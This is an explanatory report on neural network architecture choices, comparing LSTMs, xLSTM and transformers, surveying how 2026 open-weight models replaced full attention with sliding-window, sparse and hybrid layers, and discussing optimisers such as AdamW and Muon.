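To reach a remaining loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as many operations as the modern transformer, and to reach 2.5 it needed 29 times as many. The exponents imply that the gap widens by a factor of about 2.4 each time the transformer's compute grows tenfold. Removing the refinements that researchers had added to the transformer since 2017 hardly changed its exponent, so its steeper improvement with compute did not come from the later research that its popularity attracted.

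Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate the same way for every design, trying eight values at each of eleven sizes and fitting a curve to the best ones. They also removed dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, after finding that it made the LSTM worse. They took most of the LSTM's other settings from a strong 2017 recipe. They also tried two-layer LSTMs, which did worse than single-layer ones.

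The comparison used texts of only 128 tokens, which gave the transformer little chance to benefit from its long memory but also made it almost irrelevant that attention needs more computation as texts get longer. The LSTM's training passed error signals back through 32 tokens at a time, while the transformer could learn from the whole text, which may have put the LSTM at a disadvantage. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that unusually good settings could narrow the gap or even change the exponents. They found very little research on how to scale LSTMs, whereas the field spent years learning to scale transformers well, so the comparison still partly reflects the transformer's popularity.

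They also extend the curves to much larger models. They estimate an advantage of about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels, and at 2023 levels, moving from LSTMs to early-style transformers would account for a 352-fold gain. These figures are much less trustworthy than the measured ones. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, their largest transformer took around 2 × 10^17 operations to train, and the 2023 estimate assumes 65,000 times as many. Their estimate of total progress from all sources is 3,360-fold, but it ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they varied the difference between the exponents by 25 percent.

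### A recurrent network that trains in parallel

Researchers later redesigned the recurrent network to remove the serial bottleneck. The 7-billion-weight version of xLSTM, a descendant of the LSTM, is built from cells that a GPU can train in parallel. The computation it needs grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than the square of the length.

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared xLSTM with the transformer design of Meta's Llama 2 in 672 training runs. The models had between 80 million and 7 billion weights and were trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. The training texts were 8,192 tokens long, except in experiments that varied the length. At every compute budget, xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformer. These models were much larger than those of Gundlach and colleagues, so the result does not depend on a similar extrapolation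 from small models.

Beck and colleagues compared transformers with xLSTMs and counted the compute used by attention in full, because the usual estimate of training compute leaves it out and would have hidden the main difference between the two designs. They found that the best transformer and the best xLSTM of a given size had about the same loss. But xLSTM uses less compute to combine information across the text, so the same compute can train a larger model. Its advantage grows with the length of the text, because attention takes up a larger share of a transformer's compute.

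xLSTM was also faster in use. Given a prompt of 16,000 tokens, it produced its first new token in 30 to 50 percent less time than a transformer of the same size. At that length, the largest xLSTM wrote each further token faster than the smallest transformer. These measurements come from a single GPU handling one text at a time, and a company serving many users would run its models differently.

The researchers trained both designs with a recipe derived from the one for xLSTM, which may have favoured their own design. Three of the five list an affiliation with NXAI, the company whose code repositories they used. They also judged quality by loss alone, and a model with a slightly lower loss may still be worse at finding one exact detail in a long document. The study is still strong evidence that recurrence itself was not the problem. The transformer beat the recurrent networks of 2017, but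 a better recurrent network might have come much closer to matching it.

If architectures spread by selection, xLSTM or a similar design should gain share as long as its advantage holds in practical tasks. The transformer's popularity could slow this down, and developers may prefer to combine recurrent layers with attention instead of choosing between them.

### Convolution and transformers in vision

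Unlike recurrent networks, the transformer's rival in image models was never serial. A convolutional network looks for small patterns, such as edges, across an image, and a GPU can check every position at once. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, for instance 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels from an image of 224 by 224, and treats them like tokens. Both designs rely heavily on multiplying large tables of numbers, so a GPU gives neither as large an advantage over the other as it gave the transformer over the LSTM.

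Fishman and Hancox-Li reported in 2022 that transformers held the top five places on the largest image-classification benchmark and led in finding and outlining objects. But ResNets, an older family of convolutional image networks, caught up on large datasets once researchers modernised them. Part of the transformer's lead therefore seems to have come from useful practices that spread with it.

If the two designs are about equally good, the transformer most plausibly became so popular in vision because it already dominated language. A laboratory that uses one design for both text and images can share kernels, engineers and experience of what goes wrong. This benefit comes from the transformer's existing popularity, which suggests that lock-in plays a larger part in vision than it did in the replacement of the LSTM.

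The contrast between images and text does not isolate the effect of hardware, because the data also differ. Neighbouring pixels usually belong together, which suits a network that detects local patterns, whereas a word can depend on another several pages back. A design could therefore be much better for language and only equal for images for reasons unrelated to hardware. Competitive results in image classification are also weak evidence about tasks that combine images with text.

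### The costs of a single architecture

Fishman and Hancox-Li accept that a common design has benefits. For example, a researcher who works on images can now borrow methods from a paper about language. But they think the costs receive too little attention. Scientists have more reason to trust a result when different methods agree on it, and a field with only one method loses that check. A varied group of models can also outperform a group of similar models that are individually stronger. And an engineer who can apply the same design to medicine, language or images has less reason to consult an expert in any of them.

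Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman warn about arbitrary mistakes that follow people from one organisation to the next. Suppose five employers each use software that wrongly rejects 10 percent of good applicants. If the errors are independent, all five will reject only one good applicant in 100,000. If the employers use the same model, and it always makes the same decision about the same person, they will all reject the same one in ten. This is a strong argument against sharing one trained model, but a weaker one against sharing an architecture, because companies that train transformers on different data can end up with different errors.

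Fishman and Hancox-Li mention two neglected ideas from biology that help show what hardware does and does not explain. Spiking networks compute only when their inputs change, as brain cells do, and use much less energy. People have proposed them since the 1990s, but Fishman and Hancox-Li say they never caught on, in large part because they are hard to run on standard chips. Real brain cells also transform each input before adding them together, while artificial ones usually add first. Developers could often copy this feature by changing one line of code, but few have done so.

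A lack of suitable chips can't explain why the second idea failed. Fishman and Hancox-Li say it is rare because researchers care more about performance than resemblance to the brain. Selection would predict this rarity if the idea brings no clear gain, but habit could also produce it if few people have tested the idea.

### Is AI research becoming narrower?

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked for signs of lock-in in the topics that researchers write about. They began with 1.84 million articles posted on the preprint site arXiv up to August 2020 and identified those about AI. A computer model sorted the vocabulary into 750 topics according to which words appeared together, and the researchers discarded 193 that were too common or too vague. They then measured the diversity of each year's research in several ways. One of the measures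 is the Rao-Stirling index:

D = Σ p_i · p_j · d_ij

In this formula, p_i and p_j are the shares of two topics, d_ij is the distance between them, and the sum covers all pairs. Two topics at a distance of 0.8 give an index of 0.4 if each has half of the research. If one has 90 percent, the index falls to 0.144.

Both this diversity index and a measure of how evenly research is spread over topics rose strongly after 2012 and then stagnated from 2017. A third measure, based only on how different the topics are, levelled off earlier in most versions. The researchers found a broadly similar pattern when they used another topic model and another way of selecting AI papers.

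In random samples of 1,000 articles, research involving companies was less diverse than other research on every measure. Companies concentrated on subjects such as language, images, advertising and making better use of GPUs. A more detailed analysis of 188 organisations was less conclusive. The difference between companies and other organisations was statistically significant at the 5 percent level in only five of its 18 versions, though companies were narrower in all five. Some leading universities, including MIT and Stanford, also appeared narrow, but those estimates were imprecise.

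The study provides little evidence about the transformer itself. A paper that uses a transformer to translate French and one that uses it to analyse medical scans would count as covering different topics, so architectures could become more uniform while the diversity of topics rises. The stagnation also began in the year the transformer appeared, before the design had much time to affect the rest of the field. Klinger and colleagues describe their work as a study of the early stages of a possible lock-in. Stagnating diversity is compatible with lock-in, but it would also occur if researchers had tried many approaches and then concentrated on those that worked.

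### The design and the chips

The transformer's design explains much of why it replaced the LSTM. In small, reasonably matched tests, it needed 8 to 29 times fewer operations, and it also saved time by training in parallel, which those figures don't include. Its good fit with GPUs also counts as an advantage of the design under the counterfactual test, because GPUs existed independently of the transformer.

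But the effects of chips and design are hard to separate completely, because the transformer's advantage appears only at scale. If the fitted curves of Gundlach and colleagues also held for very small models, which is not a safe assumption, the LSTM and the transformer would be about equal at 10^13 operations. Their largest transformer used roughly 20,000 times that many. Without cheap parallel computing, researchers might have compared the two designs at a size where the transformer had little advantage, and might reasonably have kept the LSTM.

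Chips that engineers built after the transformer's success support the case for lock-in. On the blog Computer Architecture Today, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind describe, as Hooker does, a feedback loop between popular methods and new chips. They also present the opposing view, which they associate with the computer scientist Richard Sutton. On that view, deep learning won fairly because it makes the best use of growing compute, and a standard kind of chip lets new ideas compete on more equal terms.

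Both views are partly right, because the loop they describe centres on matrix multiplication, which multiplies large tables of numbers. Convolutional networks can use the same chips as transformers, and Beck and colleagues trained xLSTM at large scale on existing hardware. These architectures still need their own kernels and settings, but they don't need a new processor. Spiking and capsule networks suit the chips much less well. Lock-in therefore protects matrix multiplication much more strongly than it protects the transformer's way of combining information across a text.

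The comparisons also suggest what to expect from alternatives that have not been properly tested. Most of the individual refinements that Gundlach and colleagues measured saved less than half of the compute, so a randomly chosen new idea will probably bring a small gain or none. A few may be worth far more, but a small laboratory could test one fairly and still discard it. Gundlach and colleagues note that an important improvement can look modest in a small run, and that some designs might even do worse at small scale but better at large scale.

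Designs that run well on existing chips and show a benefit in cheap experiments are the most likely to replace parts of the transformer. A design that needs both a new chip and a very large training run could be better than anything now in use, but somebody would have to spend tens of millions of dollars on the chip alone before finding out.

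## How model makers have changed attention since 2025

AI agents that write code or operate other software can accumulate hundreds of thousands of tokens of text, and the computation for full attention grows with the square of the text's length. Developers have therefore begun to replace full attention in some or all of a model's layers. Full attention's share of new open-weight models fell during 2026, even though it is the part of the transformer that lock-in would be most likely to protect, because it has the most software, trained weights and engineering experience behind it.

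### What each design does with earlier tokens

While a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to compute them again. With full attention, both the memory this takes and the computation for each new token grow in proportion to the length of the text.

In sliding-window attention, each token attends only to the most recent tokens, for example the last 1,024, so the layer can discard everything older. Information from older tokens can still reach later ones, but only indirectly, through several layers. Developers therefore usually keep full attention in one of every four to seven layers.

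Sparse attention stores all earlier tokens but uses only a few of them at a time. In DeepSeek Sparse Attention, an indexer that takes little compute scores the earlier tokens and selects up to 2,048 of them, and ordinary attention then runs on only those. The layer must keep the rest because the indexer may select them for a later token.

A fixed-state layer stores no individual tokens. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, write one of the simplest kinds, Lightning Attention, as

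S_t = γ · S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

S_t is a square table of numbers, v_t and k_t are the value and key of token t, and γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The layer reads from the table by multiplying it by the current query. Each step also multiplies the older contents by γ, so if γ is 0.99, a token's contribution falls to 37 percent after 100 more tokens and to 0.004 percent after 1,000. Mamba-2 makes γ depend on the current token, so the model can learn when to discard older contents. Gated DeltaNet does this too, and it also erases what the table holds under a key before writing a new value there. Layers like these are often called linear attention because their total computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. A hybrid model combines them, or short convolutions, with ordinary attention layers.

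The table below gives the memory use of an invented model with 60 layers, each of which stores eight keys and eight values per token. Each key or value has 128 two-byte numbers, and the text is 1,048,576 tokens long. A GiB is about 1.07 billion bytes.

| Design | Earlier tokens used per new token, all layers | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention in every layer | 62.9 million | 240 GiB |
| Full attention in every fourth layer, windows of 1,024 in the rest | 15.8 million | 60 GiB |
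| Sparse attention to 2,048 tokens in every layer | 0.12 million, plus a cheap scan of all tokens | 240 GiB, plus the index |
| Full attention in every fourth layer, fixed states in the rest | 15.7 million | 60 GiB |

Sparse attention saves the most computation but no memory. In the windowed and hybrid designs, almost all of attention's remaining computation and memory use comes from the few full-attention layers.

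### MiniMax's changes of design

The Chinese company MiniMax went from hybrid to full to sparse attention in a year and a half. Its first hybrid, MiniMax-01, came out in January 2025, according to Kili Technology. The language model in that release, Text-01, mixed Lightning Attention with ordinary attention, and M1 kept this design in June. M2, released in October 2025, used full attention in all 62 layers, and so did its successors M2.5 and M2.7. In June 2026, M3 switched to sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers.

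Sun, MiniMax's head of pretraining, explained the return to full attention in the blog post *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* Sun writes that the Lightning hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the usual benchmarks, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which means combining several pieces of information to reach an answer. The team designed new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up. But nobody knew whether the tests would predict real performance in a larger model, or what other weaknesses they missed. MiniMax has published no figures for the hybrid's deficits, so outsiders cannot judge how serious they were.

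The company did publish figures for sliding windows. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the team converted some of the attention to sliding windows and continued pretraining for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. It tried different proportions of windowed and full attention, different ways of encoding position, and mixing both kinds within a layer as well as between layers. Before fine-tuning, the scores were:

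| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Learning from examples in the prompt (HELMET) | 75.8 | 72.7 |
| Extracting common words, 32,000 tokens (RULER) | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Extracting common words, 128,000 tokens (RULER) | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Retrieving several items, 32,000 tokens (RULER) | 99.0 | 99.0 |
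| Retrieving several items, 128,000 tokens (RULER) | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| Translation learned from the prompt (MTOB), one direction | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| The same, other direction | 44.8 | 27.2 |

Short tests alone would have given a developer no reason to keep full attention. After fine-tuning, full attention did better on seven of twelve benchmarks, sliding windows did better on four, and the two tied on one. Full attention led by 54.7 to 50.2 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and by 32.5 to 21.0 on a simulated telecoms support task. Sliding windows led by 67.5 to 62.3 on a similar retail task. Some of the gaps mean little, such as the 1.9-point difference on GAIA-103, which amounts to two of that test's 103 questions for AI assistants.

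These results are more mixed than MiniMax had earlier reported. *No Free Lunch* (2025), a post by LMSYS, which makes software for running models, reports MiniMax's statement that every sliding-window variant did extremely poorly on agent tasks.

### Quality or missing infrastructure?

If the designs that needed less compute really were worse at multi-hop reasoning and on long texts, MiniMax rejected them for their lower quality, as selection predicts.

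MiniMax also complained about immature infrastructure. Many linear-attention designs spend so much time moving data to and from memory that much of the chip sits idle, unless engineers write highly optimised kernels. Software for running models also relied on two techniques that worked well with full attention but not yet smoothly with linear attention. Prefix caching saves the work done on a text and reuses it when another request begins the same way, which matters for coding agents because many runs begin with the same files. In speculative decoding, a component that uses little compute drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. LMSYS adds that hardware and software were increasingly optimised for full attention. These problems support the lock-in explanation, because the tools might well have suited linear attention if it had been the standard design.

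Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, calls the deployment problems implementation constraints, not inherent limits of every efficient design. Sun also thought they seemed solvable. But one problem seems to come partly from the design itself, though better code may reduce it. Linear attention is more sensitive to rounding numbers to fewer digits, probably because the layer rewrites its state at every token and errors can build up, whereas a stored key in standard attention never changes.

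Sun writes that harder tasks need far more experimental compute before a difference becomes statistically clear. A developer who lacks the compute to find out whether a new design is worse has good reason to keep the old one, whatever it is. This protects the incumbent design even when no user benefits from its popularity. The effect doesn't fit neatly under either selection or lock-in.

MiniMax returned to full attention even though it had released two Lightning hybrids and written software for them. Its own investment therefore did not lock it into the hybrid design, but tools that the whole field shares may have contributed to its return.

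The sliding-window experiment measured how hard it was to switch designs as well as how good the new design was. The team began with a model that had already learned to use full attention. According to Sun, the attention patterns that retrieve information from far back in the text had formed early in pretraining, and further training could hardly change them. A model trained with sliding windows from the start might have done better. Sun recommended studying the long-text performance of Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss, which use such windows.

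### Why M3 uses sparse attention

When MiniMax moved away from full attention again with M3, it adopted sparse attention instead of returning to linear attention. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) say in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* that they chose it to reuse as much existing software and hardware as possible. But sparse attention also addresses the quality problem, because the model can still look up any earlier token exactly. The choice therefore fits both explanations of why MiniMax had gone back to full attention.

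The method divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens. For every new token, an index branch scores all earlier tokens with a small set of extra queries and keys, and each block takes the highest score of any token in it. The model then selects 16 blocks, always including the one that contains the current token, and runs ordinary attention on the tokens in those blocks, at most 2,048. Because each block is either selected or not, prediction errors can't train the index directly, so the developers train it to imitate the main branch's attention pattern.

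For a text of N tokens, Lai and colleagues estimate the number of operations as follows, here with index keys as long as ordinary ones:

Full attention: 2 · H · d · N²
Sparse attention: K · d · N² + 4 · H · d · N · 2,048

If 16 query heads share each set of keys, the index needs 1/32 as many operations as full attention at any length. The main branch needs 4,096/N as many, where N is the length in tokens, or 1/256 at 1,048,576 tokens. Together they need 9/256 as many, a 28.4-fold saving that matches the paper's figure. At 32,768 tokens, the saving is only 6.4-fold. The index still scans every earlier token, so the number of operations grows with the square of the length and the saving can never exceed 32-fold.

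The measured speed-up on NVIDIA's H800 chip is smaller, 14.2-fold for reading a million-token prompt and 7.6-fold for writing. MiniMax's teaser for M3 had given 9.7-fold and 15.6-fold, according to Hugging Face's *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026), so such figures depend heavily on how the company measures them.

Existing chips also shaped the method's details. A program that handles one query at a time performs about 16 operations for each byte it moves, compared with about 85 if it loads one block and gathers all the queries that selected it. Gathering queries this way works only because the model selects whole blocks, which is cruder than selecting individual tokens but suits a GPU's matrix units much better.

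In a test with 109-billion-weight models trained from scratch on 3 trillion tokens, sparse attention performed about as well as full attention, although Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a gap remains in retrieval from long texts. They also report converting finished full-attention models to sparse attention with almost no loss. By October 2026, a successor to M3 used sparse attention in all 60 layers.

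### The Qwen, Kimi and Nemotron hybrids

Other companies kept using fixed-state layers while MiniMax considered them too risky. Alibaba tried them in a side project, Qwen3-Next, with three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. It then adopted the same ratio for its flagship, Qwen3.5, in February 2026. Moonshot's Kimi Linear used 20 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and seven of latent attention. Raschka explains that Kimi Delta Attention refines Gated DeltaNet by learning a separate rate of forgetting for each channel of the state instead of one per head. Moonshot's far larger Kimi K3 keeps roughly the same ratio as Kimi Linear. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super uses a higher proportion of fixed-state layers, with 40 Mamba-2 layers and eight attention layers.

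Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* describes hybrids as a research trend that seems to be getting adopted everywhere at once. The companies chose different fixed-state mechanisms but all kept some ordinary attention, which suggests that the mixture has a real advantage. However, they also read each other's papers, so they didn't arrive at it fully independently.

Alibaba, Moonshot and NVIDIA released large hybrid models with fixed-state layers within months of MiniMax's decision, so missing infrastructure was not an insurmountable obstacle. Some of MiniMax's quality problems may have been specific to Lightning Attention, which has a fixed rate of forgetting. Ant Group, the other company in Raschka's gallery that used Lightning Attention in 2026, replaced it with Kimi Delta Attention that summer. Both developers dropped Lightning Attention while hybrids in general survived,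 which looks like selection, though neither has published a matched test of the two mechanisms.

Company benchmarks are weak evidence on this question. Ant Group claims that Ling 2.5 processes 3.5 times as many tokens per second as Moonshot's Kimi K2 at a length of 32,000 tokens. Raschka points out that the comparison is between complete systems, which differ in more than their attention.

### Counting 93 open-weight models

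Raschka's gallery lists 93 models dated between January and 23 November 2026. This report sorts each model into one category by its layers. A model with any fixed-state or convolution layers is a hybrid, but small convolutions inside an attention layer don't count. Of the rest, models with any sparse attention count as sparse. Those without it count as sliding-window if any of their layers use windows, and as full attention otherwise.

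Another version of the count leaves out 23 models that appear to reuse an earlier text model's layers unchanged, such as fine-tuned copies and models that add image input to the same design. A few of these exclusions are judgement calls.

| Attention | All, January–June | All, July–November | Without reuse, January–June | Without reuse, July–November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full in every layer | 14 (31%) | 5 (10%) | 8 (22%) | 3 (9%) |
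| Sliding-window | 14 (31%) | 16 (33%) | 13 (36%) | 13 (38%) |
| Sparse | 6 (13%) | 10 (21%) | 5 (14%) | 9 (26%) |
| Hybrid | 11 (24%) | 17 (35%) | 10 (28%) | 9 (26%) |
| Total | 45 | 48 | 36 | 34 |

Hybrids became more common only if reused designs are counted, because developers copied existing hybrids such as Qwen's and Nemotron's more often but didn't create more new ones. With or without reused designs, full attention in every layer became less common and sparse attention became more common. Three hybrids from the second half of the year also contain sparse layers, which the count doesn't show.

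The numbers are small enough that the fall from eight to three could be chance. Raschka also chooses which models to include, and one company can appear several times, as Google does with five Gemma 4 models. The gallery also doesn't show whether the makers of closed models still use full attention or dropped it years ago.

Changes within companies are better evidence because they depend less on which companies the gallery covers. MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent, Mistral and Meituan all released models with full attention in every layer in the first half of 2026, and all had released sparse or hybrid models by early November.

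Individual mechanisms spread quickly too. Among the gallery's 2026 models, only Zhipu AI's GLM line used DeepSeek Sparse Attention in the first half of the year, but Tencent, Mistral, Baidu and Moonshot had adopted it by November. Four companies released models with Kimi Delta Attention within five weeks in July and August. Developers locked into full attention would not have switched this fast.

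All 93 models still use some attention and can look up individual earlier tokens, but full attention in every layer has become less common.

### What matched studies find

Qiao and colleagues offer a reason why some ordinary attention survives. They compared a full-attention model with six models they call hybrids, which kept full attention in half their layers. In the other layers, three hybrids used sliding windows of 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens, and three used Lightning Attention, Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet. They trained each design at four sizes, with six amounts of data per size, on texts of up to 16,000 tokens.

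All seven designs predicted ordinary text about equally well. Their scores on a measure of long-context use differed widely early in training, but the differences shrank as training continued. Limiting the trained models' full-attention layers to about 2,048 tokens sharply reduced performance on long texts, while the same limit on the other layers made little difference. Even Gated DeltaNet, whose state can in principle carry information from any distance, contributed little long-range information.

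Models with larger windows learned later in training to retrieve distant information. Qiao and colleagues call this "Large-Window Laziness". A window of 2,048 tokens contains most of what the model needs to predict the next token, so the full-attention layers are trained less to retrieve information from further back. The effect supports the suspicion that the result of MiniMax's experiment depended on when sliding windows were introduced as well as on whether they work.

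The main comparison used models with at most 104 million weights, excluding vocabulary tables, and a high proportion of full attention. Kimi K3 keeps attention in only about a quarter of its layers, which may not work as well. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (Bae, Acun and colleagues, 2025) also finds that combining attention with Mamba-type layers can balance quality and efficiency well, especially on long texts.

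A hybrid may also be better than a transformer at only some tasks. Ai2, the American institute behind the Olmo models, reports that its Olmo Hybrid predicts nouns, verbs and adjectives better than a comparable transformer. It also does better when it has to follow what is happening in the text, such as working out whom a pronoun refers to. The advantage almost disappears when the next token repeats something earlier in the text. This gives developers a reason to mix the two kinds of layer instead of choosing one.

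Converting a finished model to linear attention is a different problem from training a new one. *Sliding-Window Beats Linear Attention* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues, 2026) tested a much simpler change against models that other researchers had converted. The change keeps the original model but lets each token see only the first four tokens and the most recent ones, within a total window of 64. Without any extra training, this preserved on average 99.0 percent of the original score across six short tests of knowledge and reasoning. Only one of the conversion methods did as well, at 99.1 percent. One of the original models, QwQ-32B, has identical scores with and without the window on all six tests, which looks like an error, but leaving it out would barely change the average.

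With the 64-token window, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on school mathematics, where the model has to write out its reasoning, fell from 75.6 percent to zero. With a 512-token window it scored 41.7 percent, compared with 2.8 and 29.6 percent for the two versions converted to linear attention. The study did not test hybrids that keep some full attention, so it provides little evidence about designs like Kimi K3's. The results suggest that replacing all the attention in an existing model with linear attention is difficult, at least with the modest amounts of retraining these projects used.

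Pretrained weights may therefore give sparse attention an advantage over fixed-state layers. MiniMax reports almost lossless conversion to sparse attention, and Moonshot converted Kimi K3's attention layers after pretraining. If this lock-in matters, sparse attention should spread faster among companies that already own large full-attention models, even if fixed-state hybrids are just as good when trained from scratch. New companies without old weights should show no such preference. The growing number of new sparse designs in the gallery fits the prediction for established companies, but the numbers are too small to test it properly.

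### Why the rest of the transformer stayed

Longer texts increase the computation for attention far more than for the rest of the model. Going from 8,192 to 1,048,576 tokens multiplies the feed-forward computation for the whole text by 128, but the computation for full attention by 16,384. In the gallery, 8 of 45 models from the first half of the year were built for about a million tokens of context, compared with at least 25 of 48 in the second half. None of these models uses full attention in every layer. Reducing the computation for attention also makes longer contexts practical, so causation runs both ways, but the environment clearly changed in favour of new designs.

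Attention is also easy to replace because the alternatives take in and output lists of numbers of the same length. A developer can change a few layers at a time and keep the feed-forward layers, vocabulary and training objective. This compatibility helped sparse attention spread, because it needed new kernels but left nearly everything else unchanged.

Next-token prediction, by contrast, connects the training data, the model's output and the software that generates text. The next token in a training text is already the correct answer, so developers don't have to label anything. An alternative would need an equally plentiful training signal and enough benefit to justify changing all three.

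Multi-token prediction is one way developers have innovated without leaving this design. M2 has an extra module that learns to predict tokens further ahead. In a small test model, adding it raised the score on MATH from 19.6 to 21.3. When M2 generates text, the module only drafts tokens for the main model to check, which speeds up the output without changing its quality. The stack of layers has also changed little, though a few recent models run some of their layers more than once, and one from September splits its stack into an encoder and a decoder.

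There is less evidence on why next-token prediction survives than on why attention changed. Nobody has run matched comparisons for next-token prediction like those for attention. The gallery covers only language models, so it might not list a successful model of a very different kind. Next-token prediction may be the best available method, or it may survive because so much else depends on it.

### The Frankle–Rush wager

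The researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush have a bet on whether a "Transformer-like" model will still hold the state of the art on most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027. The outcome depends on whether these changes amount to a new architecture. On *Is attention all you need?*, Manifold's play-money prediction market on the bet, the chance that a Transformer-like model will still lead rose from 56 percent in August 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026.

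Forecasters on Metaculus were far more confident about almost the same question. *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) stood at 98 percent in November 2025, with 19 forecasters. Play money and small numbers of participants may explain part of the gap. Forecasters could also agree about which models will be best but disagree about whether to call them transformers.

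Rush apparently accepts a broad definition in at least one case. A trader on Manifold reports asking him whether mixtures of experts count, and says Rush replied that they do as long as the experts are transformers. That doesn't settle whether hybrids count, which the same discussion also raised.

Other markets define "transformer" explicitly. Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* counts anything still recognisable as a modified transformer. It excludes only designs that differ from transformers at least as much as transformers differ from recurrent networks. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* requires that most of the mixing of information between tokens happen through attention, but includes linear attention. The last row of the table below adds a stricter definition for comparison and judges "most" by counting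 layers.

| Definition | MiniMax M3 | Kimi K3 | Nemotron 3 Super |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognisable as a modified transformer | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Mostly attention, including linear attention | Yes | Yes | Only if Mamba-2 counts |
| Mostly softmax attention | Yes | No | No |

The middle row reflects a difference in name more than in how the models work. Qiao and colleagues write Mamba-2 and Lightning Attention with the same equation, except that γ varies with the token in Mamba-2 and is fixed in Lightning Attention. Researchers call the first a state-space model and the second linear attention because they come from different lines of research.

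Lock-in also looks stronger or weaker depending on how a transformer is defined. If a transformer is any stack of layers that includes some softmax attention, all 93 models in the gallery qualify, and the architecture looks almost impossible to displace. If it must use full attention in every layer, only 5 of the 48 models from the second half of 2026 qualify. Frankle and Rush may also face a practical problem if closed models lead the benchmarks on 1 January, because only the makers of those models may know which kinds of layer they contain.

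## Optimisers, default settings and the training recipe

Adam and its variant AdamW have dominated deep learning for nearly a decade, as *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) points out. Developers changed attention in many models within about a year. An optimiser should be easier to replace than attention, because it is used only during training and replacing it doesn't change the software that runs the finished model. Either AdamW is hard to beat or it has remained dominant for reasons other than its quality.

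### How AdamW and Muon update the weights

A weight's gradient, g, is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The simplest optimiser moves each weight against its gradient, by an amount proportional to the gradient's size. This works badly when some weights have gradients thousands of times larger than others, because no single learning rate suits them all. Adam therefore keeps two running averages for each weight:

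m_t = β₁·m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁)·g_t
v_t = β₂·v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂)·g_t²

AdamW then changes the weight, w, as follows:

w_{t+1} = w_t − η·m_t / (√v_t + ε) − η·λ·w_t

Here η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The average m_t tracks the gradient's direction, and √v_t tracks its typical size. If a weight's gradient is always 0.001, both settle at 0.001 and the weight moves by η at each step. If the gradient is always 10, the weight also moves by η. But if the gradient alternates between 10 and −10 and β₁ is 0.9, each step is only about 5 percent of η. Because m_t and v_t start at zero, the optimiser scales them up during the first steps.

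The last term, weight decay, pulls every weight slightly towards zero. Adam users previously added this pull to the gradient, so dividing by √v_t weakened it for weights with large gradients. AdamW (2017) applies the pull separately.

Adam treats each weight as an independent number, although most weights belong to tables that a layer uses as a whole. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (Lau and Su, 2026) criticises it for this. Muon, an optimiser from 2024, works on whole tables. Suppose the averaged gradients for a small table have the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). If the gradients are steady, Adam ignores their sizes and moves all four weights equally. That changes how the layer responds to the input (1, 1) but not how it responds to (1, −1), although following the gradients exactly would change both. Muon's update has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which changes both responses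 by the same amount. In general, Muon splits the table of averaged gradients into independent directions and gives each the same strength.

Muon approximates this split with five rounds of matrix multiplication, which AI chips do quickly. In large models, developers still use Adam for the input and output vocabulary tables and for the normalisation weights, according to *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025). They also scale Muon's updates to about the size of Adam's, which probably makes the old learning rates easier to reuse. Like hybrid attention, this approach keeps part of the old practice.

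Researchers have proposed many replacements for AdamW, often claiming that they train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that these were not widely used in real pretraining, with the notable exception of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (2025), which used a variant of Muon. The K2 Team still chose AdamW for its 375-billion-weight flagship in 2026, so Muon has not fully replaced AdamW in very large models.

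### What the optimiser benchmarks found

Wen and colleagues tested eleven optimisers, and so did Semenov and colleagues. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (Schlotthauer, Kroos and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with only two others, Lion and Sophia, but on a larger model. All three teams tuned each optimiser separately.

| Study | Dense models, in weights | Best on the largest model |
|---|---|---|
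| Wen and colleagues | 130 million to 1.2 billion | Muon, SOAP and a variant of AdamW, all about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW |
| Semenov and colleagues | 124 to 720 million | AdEMAMix and MARS |
| Schlotthauer and colleagues | 2.7 billion | Sophia on loss, Lion on GPU hours, AdamW on benchmark tasks |

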